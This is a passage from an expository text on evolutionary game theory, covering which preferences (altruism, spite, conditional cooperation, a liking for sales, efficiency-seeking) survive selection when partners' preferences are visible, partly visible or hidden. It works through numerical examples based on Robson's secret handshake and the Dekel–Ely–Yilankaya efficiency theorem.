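while a resident with weight α chooses effort so that

m + kb − 2a + αkb = 0.

No mutant can do better if residents already choose what the best mutant would choose. With a = b, the two conditions agree if α = k(1 + α)/2, which gives α = k/(2 − k). The stable weight on the partner's payoff therefore equals the rate at which the partner responds to extra effort. Possajennikov (2000) derived this value in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*. Bester and Güth scale the two weights to add up to 1, which makes the weight on the partner's payoff k/2.

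With k = 0.5, the stable weight is α = 1/3. Both players choose 0.75 and get 0.469, which closes a little under half of the gap between 0.444 and 0.5. Two players with α = 1 would each get 0.5, but that weight would not last, whether rare or common. A mutant with α = 1 among residents with α = 1/3 chooses 0.9 while its partner chooses 0.8, and it gets 0.45, less than the residents' 0.469. In a population where everybody has α = 1, a mutant with α = 1/3 gets 0.52, more than the residents' 0.5.

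DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton note in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the stable outcome comes close to efficiency as k approaches 1. They say this result depends on two restrictions. Players cannot ignore their partner's preferences and simply fix an effort, and they cannot have preferences outside the family of weights, such as generosity only towards their own kind.

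### Spite, and sellers who care about sales

If k is negative, each player's effort lowers the return on the other's, as when two boats fish the same lake. Efforts are then strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one player does, the less the other wants to do. With k = −0.5 and m = 1, two self-interested players choose 0.4 each and get 0.16. The formula gives a stable weight of −0.2, which is spite. A rare spiteful mutant chooses 0.421, its self-interested partner responds by reducing effort to 0.395, and the mutant gets 0.161. Once everybody is spiteful, partners no longer reduce their effort in this way. All choose 0.417 and get 0.156, which is less than the self-interested population got and below the best available, 0.167. Bester and Güth missed this outcome because they allowed no negative weights, which ruled out spite. Possajennikov and Friedel Bolle pointed out the restriction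 in 2000.

Alger and Weibull generalise the pattern. When players can see each other's preferences and pair up at random, selection favours altruism if efforts are strategic complements, spite if they are substitutes, and self-interest if neither player's effort affects how much the other wants to do. An altruist does more of whatever helps the partner and less of whatever harms them. The partner responds by doing the same if efforts are complements, which benefits the altruist, and the opposite if they are substitutes, which harms the altruist. The survey suggests that people who lived by hunting big game, where efforts reinforce each other, may have evolved more altruism than people who lived by gathering scarce food. This is an implication of the model, and the survey cites no data for it.

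A market with two sellers shows how far selection can push preferences in the wrong direction. In Dufwenberg and Güth's *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (1997), each seller decides how much to put on the market, and the price is 1 minus the total. If production costs are negligible, a seller who offers x while the other offers y earns a profit of x(1 − x − y), which is the effort game with k = −1 and m = 1. Sellers may also enjoy selling itself, which adds β to their utility per unit sold. The stable β approaches 1/5 as costs become negligible. The table gives one seller's profit when each seller either cares only about profit or has β = 1/5.

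| | Rival wants only profit | Rival also likes selling |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only profit | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| Also likes selling | 0.124 | 0.080 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between preferences. Whatever the rival's preferences, a seller who likes selling makes more profit than one who cares only about profit, because the rival expects them to sell more and so produces less. When both like selling, both make less profit than if they cared only about profit, but customers gain because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.2. Alger and Weibull describe a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in which the owners of two firms choose what to reward their managers for. The owners reward sales as well as profit, for the same reason and with the same effect on quantities.

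The outcome also depends on which family of preferences the modeller allows. The next table gives fitness in the effort game with m = 1 when everyone is self-interested, when selection acts on the weight players give their partner's payoff, and when it acts on a liking for one's own effort, similar to the sellers' liking for sales.

| k | Self-interested | Weight on partner's payoff | Liking for own effort | Best possible |
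|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| −1 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

The stable liking for one's own effort is k²m/(4 − 2k − k²), which is positive whether k is positive or negative. Heifetz and colleagues study the same bias and interpret it as overconfidence about what one's own effort will bring. So overconfidence evolves both where it helps everybody and where it harms everybody. Within either family, selection favours preferences that make the partner respond favourably, which also brings the two players closer to the efficient outcome only in some games.

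### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Effort can change by small amounts, but players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can only cooperate or defect. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, by Mohammad Salahshour and Iain Couzin, applies weighted altruism to games of this kind. Each player puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the partner's payoff and 1 − λ on their own. The payoffs are R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator.

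Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a player a utility of R and defecting gives (1 − λ)T + λS. Cooperating is better if λ is above (T − R)/(T − S). Against a defector, defecting gives P and cooperating gives (1 − λ)S + λT, so defecting is better if λ is below (P − S)/(T − S). These two thresholds divide all possible players into four types:

- Unconditional cooperators have a weight above both thresholds and always cooperate.
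- Unconditional defectors have a weight below both and always defect.
- Conditional cooperators are above (T − R)/(T − S) and below (P − S)/(T − S), so they want to match what the partner does.
- Conditional defectors are above (P − S)/(T − S) and below (T − R)/(T − S), so they want to do the opposite of what the partner does.

Conditional cooperators and conditional defectors cannot both exist in the same game, because that would require each threshold to be lower than the other. Conditional cooperators exist if T − R is less than P − S, meaning a player gains less by defecting on a cooperator than by defecting on a defector. The partner's cooperation then makes cooperating more attractive, which is the two-action counterpart of strategic complements.

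In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Salahshour and Couzin set T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1 and vary R. People cooperate with a cooperator if their weight is above (5 − R)/5, and with a defector if it is above 1/5, so conditional cooperators exist only if R is above 4. At R = 3, people with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 are conditional defectors, who cooperate only with defectors and get nothing from them. They die out, as does everyone else who ever cooperates. At R = 4.5, people with weights between 0.1 and 0.2 are conditional cooperators, and cooperation can begin to spread.

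However, cooperation does not stabilise. Two conditional cooperators face a coordination game with two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which both randomise. In the main version of the model they play the mixed one, and with R = 4.5 and λ = 0.15 each cooperates half of the time. The table gives the fitness of the row type when it meets the column type.

| | Defector | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator |
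|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.625 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional cooperators can invade a population of defectors because they do as well as defectors against defectors and better among themselves. Unconditional cooperators then spread among the conditional ones, who always cooperate with them. As conditional cooperators become scarce, defectors gain from exploiting the unconditional ones, and the cycle starts again. In the simulations, which begin with 10,000 self-interested individuals, all three types persist and their shares rise and fall in this cycle. Cooperation also evolves when pairs always settle on one of the two pure equilibria instead.

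In the running example, the thresholds (3 − 2)/(3 + 1) and (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) both equal 1/4. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 whatever the partner does, so a weight that makes someone willing to give to a cooperator makes them equally willing to give to a defector. No weight λ therefore produces a conditional cooperator. People with a weight above 1/4 cooperate with everybody and die out, like the altruists with α = 1/2 described earlier. Valuing mutual cooperation at 4 can produce conditional cooperation because it is not a form of weighted altruism.

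According to the abstract, altruistic agents solve all the known strategic problems of two-person, two-strategy games. This is too broad for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where weighted altruism fails whenever T + S is at least R + P. Weighted altruism does better in the Stag Hunt with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, where anyone with a weight above 1/2 hunts stag whatever the partner does. A self-interested partner who can see this does best to hunt stag too, so both get 3, while residents who hunt hare together get 1. A rare altruistic mutant can thus start the move to the better convention, which a rare mutant with a fixed strategy cannot do. This works only if a hare hunter benefits from having a stag hunter as a partner. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting hare gives 1 whatever the partner does, so even a strong altruist has no reason to hunt stag alone.

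Salahshour and Couzin also compare their agents with agents who inherit "cooperate" or "defect" and play against neighbours on a grid. Cooperation evolves under a wider range of conditions when preferences evolve. But only the agents with preferences can tell what kind of partner they have, and Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that a comparison with models of reputation would have had to give both kinds of agent this ability. Part of the difference therefore comes from this ability, which fixed strategies can also use when players have a record of past behaviour.

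### What holds in almost every game

The models so far each fix a game and a family of preferences, whereas Heifetz and colleagues look for results that hold across games. In their model, two players choose actions from a continuous range, and each maximises their own fitness plus a distortion, called a disposition, such as altruism, a concern for status or overconfidence. A disposition can vary in strength, and a player whose disposition has strength zero is purely self-interested. In almost every such game, and for almost every disposition, some strength other than zero gives a player higher fitness against self-interested opponents than pure self-interest would. Therefore, under any process in which fitter types gain share, the population does not converge to pure self-interest.

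The proof separates two effects of a slight disposition: the change in the player's own action and the opponent's response to it. A self-interested player is already at the best reply, where a smooth payoff function is nearly flat, so a small change in their own action reduces their payoff by a negligible amount. This argument does not apply to the effect of the opponent's response. In the effort game with k = 0.5, an altruist with α = 1/3 among self-interested residents loses 0.0037 through their own extra effort and gains 0.0055 through the resident's. If α is a tenth as large, the loss shrinks to about a hundredth of its former size, but the gain shrinks only to about an eleventh.

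"Almost every" means, roughly, that a game drawn at random would be an exception with probability zero. The exceptions include games in which the opponent has no reason to respond, such as the effort game with k = 0. The theorem undermines the argument, which Heifetz and colleagues attribute to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates every firm that doesn't act as if it maximised profit.

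However, the theorem does not favour cooperation. In some games slight altruism helps a player and slight spite normally hurts, while in others the reverse is true. The theorem rules out convergence to pure self-interest but does not identify where the population ends up, and the outcome may be worse for everyone, as it is for the two sellers.

The argument also doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection there is an extreme action that a slight change in preferences doesn't move. In the running example, a player with a weight of 0.05 on the partner's payoff still defects, as a self-interested player would, so neither player's action changes. Only a preference strong enough to change the player's choice can matter, and Heifetz and colleagues say that such games need an analysis of large changes in preferences instead of small ones. Infinitely repeated games are difficult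 for another reason. Because of the folk theorem, they usually have many equilibria close together, and whether a slight disposition helps can depend on which one the players move to.

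## Why only efficient outcomes are stable when preferences are visible

The models of visible preferences so far each allowed one family of preferences, and the result depended on which family it was. If mutation can instead produce any preference, and players see each other's preferences, a population is safe from mutants only if every pair in it reaches the efficient outcome. This argument developed from a model of strategies in which mutants recognise each other by a signal.

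### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson described that model in 1990, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. Maskin's mutants used a similar trick against alternators, but unlike Robson's, they needed a repeated game and an occasional mistake.

In the coordination game, convention a gives each player 2, convention b gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives both 0. If everyone plays b, mutants who always choose a will die out unless they are already common. Robson's mutants carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff, such as a raised eyebrow, and look for it in others. They play a with anyone who signals and b with everyone else, so they get 1 from residents and 2 from each other. At a share of 1% they average 1.01, while residents average 1, so they spread, and their lead grows as they become more common. When everyone signals, everyone plays a. Nobody gains by faking the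 signal, since a player who signals and then plays b gets 0.

The trick needs a signal that residents neither use nor respond to. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, recall two ways in which residents can prevent it. First, they may already use every available signal, so a mutant can't stand out. For example, if there are only two signals and half of the residents use each one without meaning anything by it, a mutant who plays a with the users of one signal gets 0 from half of the population. Second, residents may respond to an unfamiliar signal with an action that hurts the sender. Neither defence is very secure. A signal that nobody responds to has no effect on fitness, so its use can drift to zero, leaving the residents vulnerable again.

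In the Prisoner's Dilemma the handshake works only for a while, because mimics who fake the signal do better than those who honour it. In the running example, a few handshakers, who signal, cooperate with other signallers and defect against everyone else, can invade a population of defectors. They get 0 from residents and 2 from each other, so they spread. Suppose handshakers then make up a share h of the population, and mimics, who signal but always defect, a share m. Handshakers average 2h − m, mimics 3h and silent defectors 0. Mimics therefore always get h + m more than handshakers, who dwindle until nobody cooperates. Robson concludes that a population can reach the better outcome of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma temporarily but not permanently.

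A new signal can start the process again. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) model this cycle using signals that lower the sender's payoff. Handshakers displace defectors, mimics displace handshakers, and then a group with a different handshake arises. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average, though in the published version (2001) they claim only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. With more frequent mutations, the 1999 simulations show that cooperation can last for long periods, and that it does better when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when the gain from defecting alone is small. However, in some cases raising that gain increases cooperation.

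Other models with costly signals behave similarly. Heller and Mohlin add a slightly costly handshake to their model of strangers who see each other's records. If players gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, mutants who signal and defect undo the cooperation among handshakers, and mutants who defect without paying for the signal then return the population to where it began. If players gain more by defecting against a defector, cooperation based on records stays stable even when they can use a handshake. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), too, no agreed response to a signal stays secure for long, and selection keeps moving towards newly favourable signals. How common a signal becomes depends more on its net benefit than on its cost.

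### A signal that nobody can fake

Players who can see a partner's preference can see what determines the partner's choice, because anyone who has the preference acts on it. A signal such as a raised eyebrow has no effect on what its sender does next, so a mimic can give the signal and still defect.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved the general result for visible preferences in 2007. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, credit them with advancing the method by allowing every possible preference and letting the probability of seeing a partner's preferences take any value. The theorem in this section covers the case where players always see their partners' preferences.

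In their model, a population contains one or more preference types in given shares, and each type has a settled way of playing against each other type. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya call the shares and the ways of playing together a configuration. Each pair must play a Nash equilibrium in terms of their own utilities, and two players of the same type use the same strategy with each other. A configuration is stable if it meets two conditions:

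- all the types in it have the same average fitness; and
- whatever new type enters, if its share is small enough, no resident type ends up with lower fitness than the newcomers, in any equilibrium that residents and newcomers might play with each other.

Residents go on treating each other as they did before the mutants arrived. A mutant that does just as well as the residents doesn't upset stability, so this requirement is weaker than Maynard Smith and Price's. It is demanding in another way, because a configuration is unstable if any kind of mutant does better than the residents in any equilibrium.

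### The proof

The efficient fitness, F, is the most that two players can each get when both use the same strategy. In the running example, F is 2. By the theorem, every player in a stable configuration gets F in every meeting.

The proof uses a mutant who is indifferent between all outcomes. Such a mutant is unlikely to exist, but is useful because every action is a best reply for them. The mutant can therefore play any action in equilibrium, provided that the partner's action is also a best reply.

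Suppose that two members of some resident type, X, get less than F when they meet. A few indifferent mutants then enter and treat every resident exactly as X does. The residents already play a best reply to X's behaviour, so they can respond to the mutants as they respond to X. The mutants then get the same as X against residents. Against a mutant, X gets what it gets against another X, which is less than F, but two mutants who meet play the efficient strategy and get F. The mutants therefore do better on average than X, however few they are, so the configuration is not stable.

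Self-interested residents in the running example all defect. Indifferent mutants can defect against them and cooperate with each other. If mutants are 1% of the population, they average 0.02 and the residents average 0. This works like the secret handshake, with the preference itself as the signal. A mimic would have to look indifferent while wanting something else, and players who see preferences would notice.

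It remains to show that members of different types also get F from each other. Suppose indifferent mutants instead treat each resident type as the most successful resident does against that type. If some residents did better than others against a type Y, the mutants' average against residents would exceed the residents' common average, and the configuration would be unstable. In a stable configuration, then, all residents, including Y's own members, do equally well against Y. Since Y's members get F from each other, all residents get F from Y. The same holds for every type.

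This shows that an inefficient population is never completely safe from mutants, but not that mutants will soon replace it. A self-interested resident and an indifferent mutant might settle on a different equilibrium, in which the mutant cooperates and loses 1 each time. Even in the favourable equilibrium, mutants gain only when they meet each other, so their average gain is tiny while they are rare. André objected to the signalling mutants in repeated games that any stronger force will outweigh such a weak one, and the same objection applies here.

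### When an efficient outcome is stable

Under the theorem, only efficient outcomes can be stable, but a stable outcome may not exist. However, if the efficient outcome is also a strict equilibrium in terms of fitness, some population that plays it is stable.

Let F be the highest fitness that two players can get when both use the same strategy, and let a be a strategy that gives them F. Suppose all residents have preferences that make a their best action whatever their partner does. A mutant who plays something else against residents loses fitness in nearly every meeting. A mutant who plays a against residents gets F, as residents do. Two mutants who meet use the same strategy, so they can't get more than F either. In the coordination game, for example, residents who always play the better convention get 2 in every meeting, and no mutant can average more.

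Tu and Juang extend the analysis to games in which partners come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. An outcome is efficient in these games if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. They find that only efficient outcomes are stable when preferences are visible, and that with two populations an efficient strict equilibrium is stable, as before. With three or more, it may not be, because mutants can trade favours.

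Suppose, for instance, that players in three roles each get 5, and that anyone who deviates alone loses. If players 1 and 2 deviate together, player 1 gains 3 and player 2 loses 1. If players 2 and 3 do, player 2 gains 3 and player 3 loses 1, and if players 3 and 1 do, player 3 gains 3 and player 1 loses 1. Every joint deviation hurts somebody, so the original outcome is efficient. But mutants in all three roles who deviate whenever two of them meet will gain 3 about as often as they lose 1, so they do better than the residents. To rule this out, Tu and Juang require that every deviation by a group lower the sum of the group's payoffs.

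### What the argument assumes

The efficiency theorem rests on four premises:

1. Players see each other's preferences before they play.
2. Mutation can produce any preference, including indifference between all outcomes.
3. Players play an equilibrium of what they want, and they reach it before selection changes the population.
4. Players meet at random in a very large population.

It follows that a population which is safe from every rare mutant gives every pair the efficient fitness.

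The proof relies on visible preferences so that mutants can tell each other from residents and nobody can pose as a mutant. If preferences were hidden, a mutant would have to behave the same way towards everyone. However, Heller and Mohlin find that in almost every game only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if cleverer players sometimes deceive others about what they want. The next section covers preferences that are hidden, partly visible or faked.

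The theorem conflicts with some results of the previous section because of its premise about mutation. In the effort game with k = 0.5, altruists with a weight of 1/3 choose an effort of 0.75 each and get 0.469. No other weight does better against them, but indifferent mutants, who are outside that family of preferences, can do better overall. They can choose 0.75 with residents and 1 with each other, which gives them 0.469 and 0.5. The two sellers who like selling are vulnerable in the same way. They offer 0.4 each and make 0.080, while mutants who offer 0.4 against residents and 0.25 against each other make 0.125 when they meet. Efficiency here means efficiency for the two players only. When two mutants meet, they act as a cartel, and their customers pay 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the residents' customers.

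How plausible it is that any preference can arise depends on what produces mutations. Genes and upbringing may not be able to produce a person who is indifferent to everything, or one who distinguishes finely between kinds of partner. But the proof doesn't need total indifference. In the running example, the conditional cooperator who values mutual cooperation at 4 can also invade a population of defectors, because two such players can cooperate with each other while defecting against residents.

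Under the equilibrium premise, residents can respond to the mutant as they do to the type it copies. The premise does not determine which equilibrium a pair will reach when there are several, so the definition of stability takes all of them into account.

This conclusion seems to depend less on random matching than on the other premises. Wang and Wu replace random matching with partner choice. In their model, two people who would both be better off together can leave their partners, and couples can coordinate their actions, for instance by tossing a coin. They find that if everyone is of one type, and that type does at least as well as every rival at any population shares, almost every pair must still reach the highest total payoff. However, matching matters a great deal for which preferences survive, as the case of people who want efficiency will show.

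### Who survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome of the running example, so by the theorem it is the only outcome that could be stable. The partial converse doesn't apply, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness. Cooperation is stable only if some preferences lead two residents to cooperate and also prevent mutants from invading.

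People who always cooperate have no such protection against a defector, because they want to cooperate even when they can see that the other person will defect.

Conditional cooperators do better, though most of them can still be exploited. If the partner cooperates with probability p, a player who values mutual cooperation at 4 and otherwise cares only about fitness gets a utility of 4p − (1 − p) from cooperating and 3p from defecting. This player is therefore willing to cooperate only if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. A player who values mutual cooperation less needs a higher probability, and one who values it at about 3.11 needs 90%.

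Suppose that residents are willing to cooperate only if the other player has at least a 50% chance of cooperating, and a rare mutant requires 90%. When they meet, there are three equilibria: both cooperate, both defect, or both randomise. If they randomise, each cooperates just often enough to make the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the resident cooperates 90% of the time and the mutant 50%. The mutant receives 3 in 90% of meetings and gives up 1 in half of them, for an average of 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2, while the resident averages 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Residents average 2 when they meet each other, so the more demanding mutant can invade.

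The same thing can happen to the new residents. If residents need a chance t and mutants need a chance s, the mutants average 3s − t when both randomise. This is more than 2 if s is above (2 + t)/3, which is possible for every t below 1. The table shows the best-known resident types, each with a mutant that can exploit it.

| Chance of cooperation that residents need | Chance that mutants need | Mutant's fitness against residents | Residents' fitness with each other |
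|---|---|---|---|
| None, they always cooperate | Mutants never cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.07 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 2.007 | 2 |
| 100% | Any | At most 2 | 2 |

The only type that survives is willing to cooperate when its partner is certain to cooperate, and defects if there is any doubt. These players value mutual cooperation at exactly 3, the same as defecting against a cooperator. A mutant that always cooperates with them gives up 1 in every meeting and receives at most 3, and any other mutant receives nothing, so no mutant can average more than 2 against these residents. Mutants can't average more than 2 against each other either, so the configuration is stable.

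### Objections to the surviving type

The surviving player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the partner is certain to cooperate, and strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that the partner will defect. Cooperation is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, and many game theorists assume that sensible players avoid weakly dominated actions. Two players who demand certainty can also both defect. That equilibrium is strict in terms of their utilities, whereas the cooperative one depends on both players choosing to cooperate when they are indifferent.

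If players never use weakly dominated actions, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable configuration. A population of defectors can be invaded through the secret handshake, and every type that cooperates for a positive reason can be invaded by a more demanding type. Cooperation need not disappear, because members of each successive type can cooperate with each other. Fitness falls while two types coexist but can return to 2 after each replacement. A mutant's advantage also shrinks as the residents become more demanding. Against residents who need a chance t that their opponent will cooperate, it is always smaller than 1 − t, so against residents who need 99%, it is less than 0.01.

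The objection still holds when players make mistakes, though its details change. Suppose every player does the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time. Nobody can then offer more than a 99% chance of cooperation, so players who demand certainty never cooperate. By the same reasoning as before, the surviving type is now the players who demand exactly 99%. They too are indifferent when they cooperate, and they would stop cooperating if the rate of mistakes rose to 2%.

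Drift is a further threat. Among residents who demand certainty, people who always cooperate can get 2 in every meeting, as the residents do. The definition of stability allows ties, so their number can grow by chance. A rare defector gets 3 from each of these cooperators and 0 from the residents, so defectors earn more than everyone else once unconditional cooperators exceed two thirds of the population. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in repeated games.

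A preference that depends on who the partner is, as well as on what the two players do, avoids the difficulty about weak dominance. Players might strictly prefer to cooperate with their own type and to defect against everyone else. When two of them meet, cooperation is the best action whatever the other does, so they don't need to be indifferent or to settle on the right equilibrium. Every mutant gets at most 0 from them, whereas they get 2 from each other. They can also invade a population of defectors, since they defect against the residents and cooperate among themselves. Wang and Wu credit Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics with showing in 2009 that types that discriminate this way are stable when preferences are visible or almost so. However, such players are hostile to outsiders, and even someone who cooperates with everyone gets nothing from them.

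### A game with no stable outcome

In some games, the theorem rules out every outcome as stable, even if players are willing to use weakly dominated actions. An example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players who meet get 2 if the place is their favourite and 1 if it is the other's. Two players who follow the same rule do best, averaging 3/4 each, if each chooses between the two places by a private coin toss. By the theorem, a stable population would have to behave this way.

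But people toss a coin between two actions only if they like both equally well. A resident who meets someone tossing a coin is therefore just as happy going to either place. Suppose an indifferent mutant also tosses a coin, and residents who meet the mutant always go to the place where meeting gives the mutant 2. This is an equilibrium, because neither player would prefer to do anything else. The pair meet half of the time, so the mutant averages 1. Residents average 3/4 with each other, so the population is not stable. Since every other way of playing is inefficient, no configuration is stable in this game.

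The problem arises because the efficient rule is a private coin toss, which leaves residents with no firm preference that could protect them. If the couple tossed a coin together, they would avoid this problem, since neither would gain by ignoring the result. Wang and Wu's model of partner choice allows a shared toss.

### What happens to people who want efficiency

Selection need not favour people who want efficiency, even though only efficient outcomes can be stable. In the running example, a gift raises the total whatever the partner does, so efficiency-seekers always cooperate. They are therefore vulnerable to the same invaders as any other unconditional cooperators. Being visible doesn't help them, because they cooperate whatever they see in a partner, so partners have no reason to earn their cooperation.

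Efficiency-seekers can survive in games where cooperating with each other doesn't expose them to exploitation. In the coordination game, they are safe if they all play the better convention, since a mutant who plays the other one gets at most 1. But if they start at the worse convention, they can stay there until a group with a secret handshake displaces them. A preference for efficiency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play.

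If the efficiency-seekers in the running example can choose their partners, one who is paired with a defector can leave for another efficiency-seeker, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Both efficiency-seekers want this, so the defectors end up with each other and get 0, while efficiency-seekers get 2. Wang and Wu prove that with visible preferences and partner choice, efficiency-seekers do at least as well as any rival in every game where efficient play gives both partners the same payoff.

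Efficiency-seekers lose ground when efficient play gives the two players unequal payoffs. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, two players can produce a total of 10 only if one takes 2 and the other 8, and they get 3 each if they both act selfishly. Two efficiency-seekers who toss a coin for the better role average 5. But an efficiency-seeker is equally content to take the 2 every time, since the total is still 10. Rivals who want efficiency first and the larger share second take the 8 whenever they are paired with an efficiency-seeker, so they average more than 5 while the efficiency-seekers average less. Putting a fixed weight between 0 and 1 on the partner's payoff doesn't solve the problem, because for every such weight Wang and Wu can construct a game in which players with that weight lose out.

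The rivals in this example belong to a class that prevails in every game when people can choose their partners and see each other's preferences. With random matching, they would do badly here. They value mutual cooperation and regard all other outcomes as equally worthless, so they have no reason to refuse to cooperate with a defector. In one equilibrium they do cooperate with defectors, who get 3. With partner choice, they would leave the defectors. Which preference does well therefore depends on how people meet, though efficient play wins under both arrangements.

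Many motives can also produce the same behaviour. The player who demands certainty in the Prisoner's Dilemma may get a bonus from mutual cooperation that raises its value from 2 to 3, or may feel guilt that lowers the value of defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 2. Either motive leads to the same choices against every partner, so selection can't favour one over the other.

Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, apply the 2007 definition of stability to visible moral principles in two-action games. They model five principles from moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) as changes to the fitness payoffs that a player acts on. Every such game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moralities can live side by side. Fairness is stable in all of these games and care only in some.

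In some games, a moral principle can be so strong that it outweighs fitness entirely and still be stable, but never in a game where it makes people better off than self-interest would. The running example suggests why. A player with a bonus B of at least 1 for mutual cooperation cooperates only if the partner's chance of cooperating is at least 1/B. With a bonus of exactly 1, the player must be certain the partner will cooperate, and survives. With a bonus of 100, a 1% chance is enough, and a mutant who requires a 99% chance can average 2.96 at that player's expense.

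## What happens when preferences are hidden, half seen or faked

The proof that only efficient outcomes are stable relies on players seeing each other's preferences. People show signs of what they want, but the signs are imperfect, and some people gain by faking them.

### When nobody can see a partner's preferences

If players know how common each type is but learn nothing about their own partner, they have to treat all partners alike. In the running example, everyone then receives gifts at the same rate, r, and a player's fitness is 3r minus the player's own rate of giving. The type that gives least therefore has the highest fitness, whatever its preferences.

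The conditional cooperators who value mutual cooperation at 4 give if they expect at least half of their partners to give. If 10% of the population always defect, the conditional cooperators still give and average a payoff of 1.7, while the defectors average 2.7. The defectors' share therefore grows until it passes one half. The conditional cooperators then stop giving, although they are still almost half of the population and still prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome. Everyone gets 0, and selection stops because both types now behave identically.

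The general argument is similar. Let s be the residents' average way of playing and, as before, let w(x, y) be the fitness of someone who plays x against y. Every player faces s, whatever their own type. If s is not a best reply to itself in terms of fitness, then w(y, s) > w(s, s) for some action y. Suppose a few mutants enter who always want to play y. Residents still meet almost only each other. If they keep playing roughly as before, the mutants earn more than they do. If so few mutants are enough to change the residents' play substantially, the outcome was not stable. Either way, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with fitness as payoffs.

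Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, traces this result to two papers from 2001. Ok and Vega-Redondo found that when players cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours preferences that match material payoffs. Ely and Yilankaya found that stable preferences can support only Nash equilibria, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later proved this for a model that allows every possible preference. The population has to be large, because in a small one spite can spread, since harming a partner also lowers the average payoff that the spiteful type has to beat.

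When preferences are hidden, selection on preferences thus leads to the same outcomes as selection on strategies. Players again defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coordination game, both conventions are stable again, since mutants who cannot recognise each other cannot use a secret handshake. Gamba quotes Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson as writing in 2011 that the approach with unobservable preferences "leads to no new results".

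Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, goes further and concludes that hidden preferences leave room only for material ones. This is right about behaviour but less so about preferences, because a type that behaves like a self-interested player earns the same as one. The conditional cooperators above can therefore survive as long as they have no occasion to cooperate.

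In Gamba's model, the result also requires players to have correct beliefs about how others behave. Two players take turns. Player 1 can stop the game at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 nothing, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 2, or pass back. If player 2 passes back, player 1 either takes 3 and leaves player 2 with 1, or takes 2 and leaves player 2 with 4. Altruists want the largest total, so they always pass and choose the last option. Selfish players initially expect little generosity and stop at their first chance. Stopping ends the game, so they never learn what their partner would have done and they stay pessimistic.

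If altruists make up a share q of the population, and everyone is equally likely to play either role, altruists average 3q and selfish players 0.5 + q. Altruists earn more when they exceed a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are. At a share of one half, altruists average 1.5 and selfish players 1. A selfish player with correct beliefs would average 1.75 there, so altruists stay ahead only while selfish players have wrong beliefs. Altruists get no such advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player does best by defecting whatever he or she believes.

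### Seeing some of the time

Between these extremes, each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p, independently of whether the partner sees theirs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya give an example in which even a very small p makes a difference. If both players choose a, they get 6 each, and if both choose b, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose a gets 0 and the other gets 5. Everyone plays b, which is a strict equilibrium.

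Now a few mutants enter who are indifferent between all outcomes. They play a when they see that their partner is another mutant, and b otherwise. Against residents they get 2, as residents do. When two mutants meet, there are three possibilities:

- Both see, with probability p², and they get 6 each.
- Only one sees, with probability 2p(1 − p). That player gets 0 and the other 5, an average of 2.5.
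- Neither sees, with probability (1 − p)², and they get 2 each.

Their average payoff against each other is therefore 6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)², which simplifies to 2 + p + 3p². The residents get 2, so the mutants are ahead for every p above zero. At p = 0.1 the mutants average 2.13 against each other, but if they make up 1% of the population, their overall lead is only 0.0013.

The example works because a mutant who plays a alone loses 2 but raises the partner's payoff by 3. At low p, most of the gain comes from these one-sided favours rather than from coordination. In the coordination game with conventions worth 2 and 1, where a mismatch gives both players nothing, the same mutants average 2p² + (1 − p)² against each other, which exceeds the residents' 1 only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.1 they get 0.83, so they cannot invade the worse convention.

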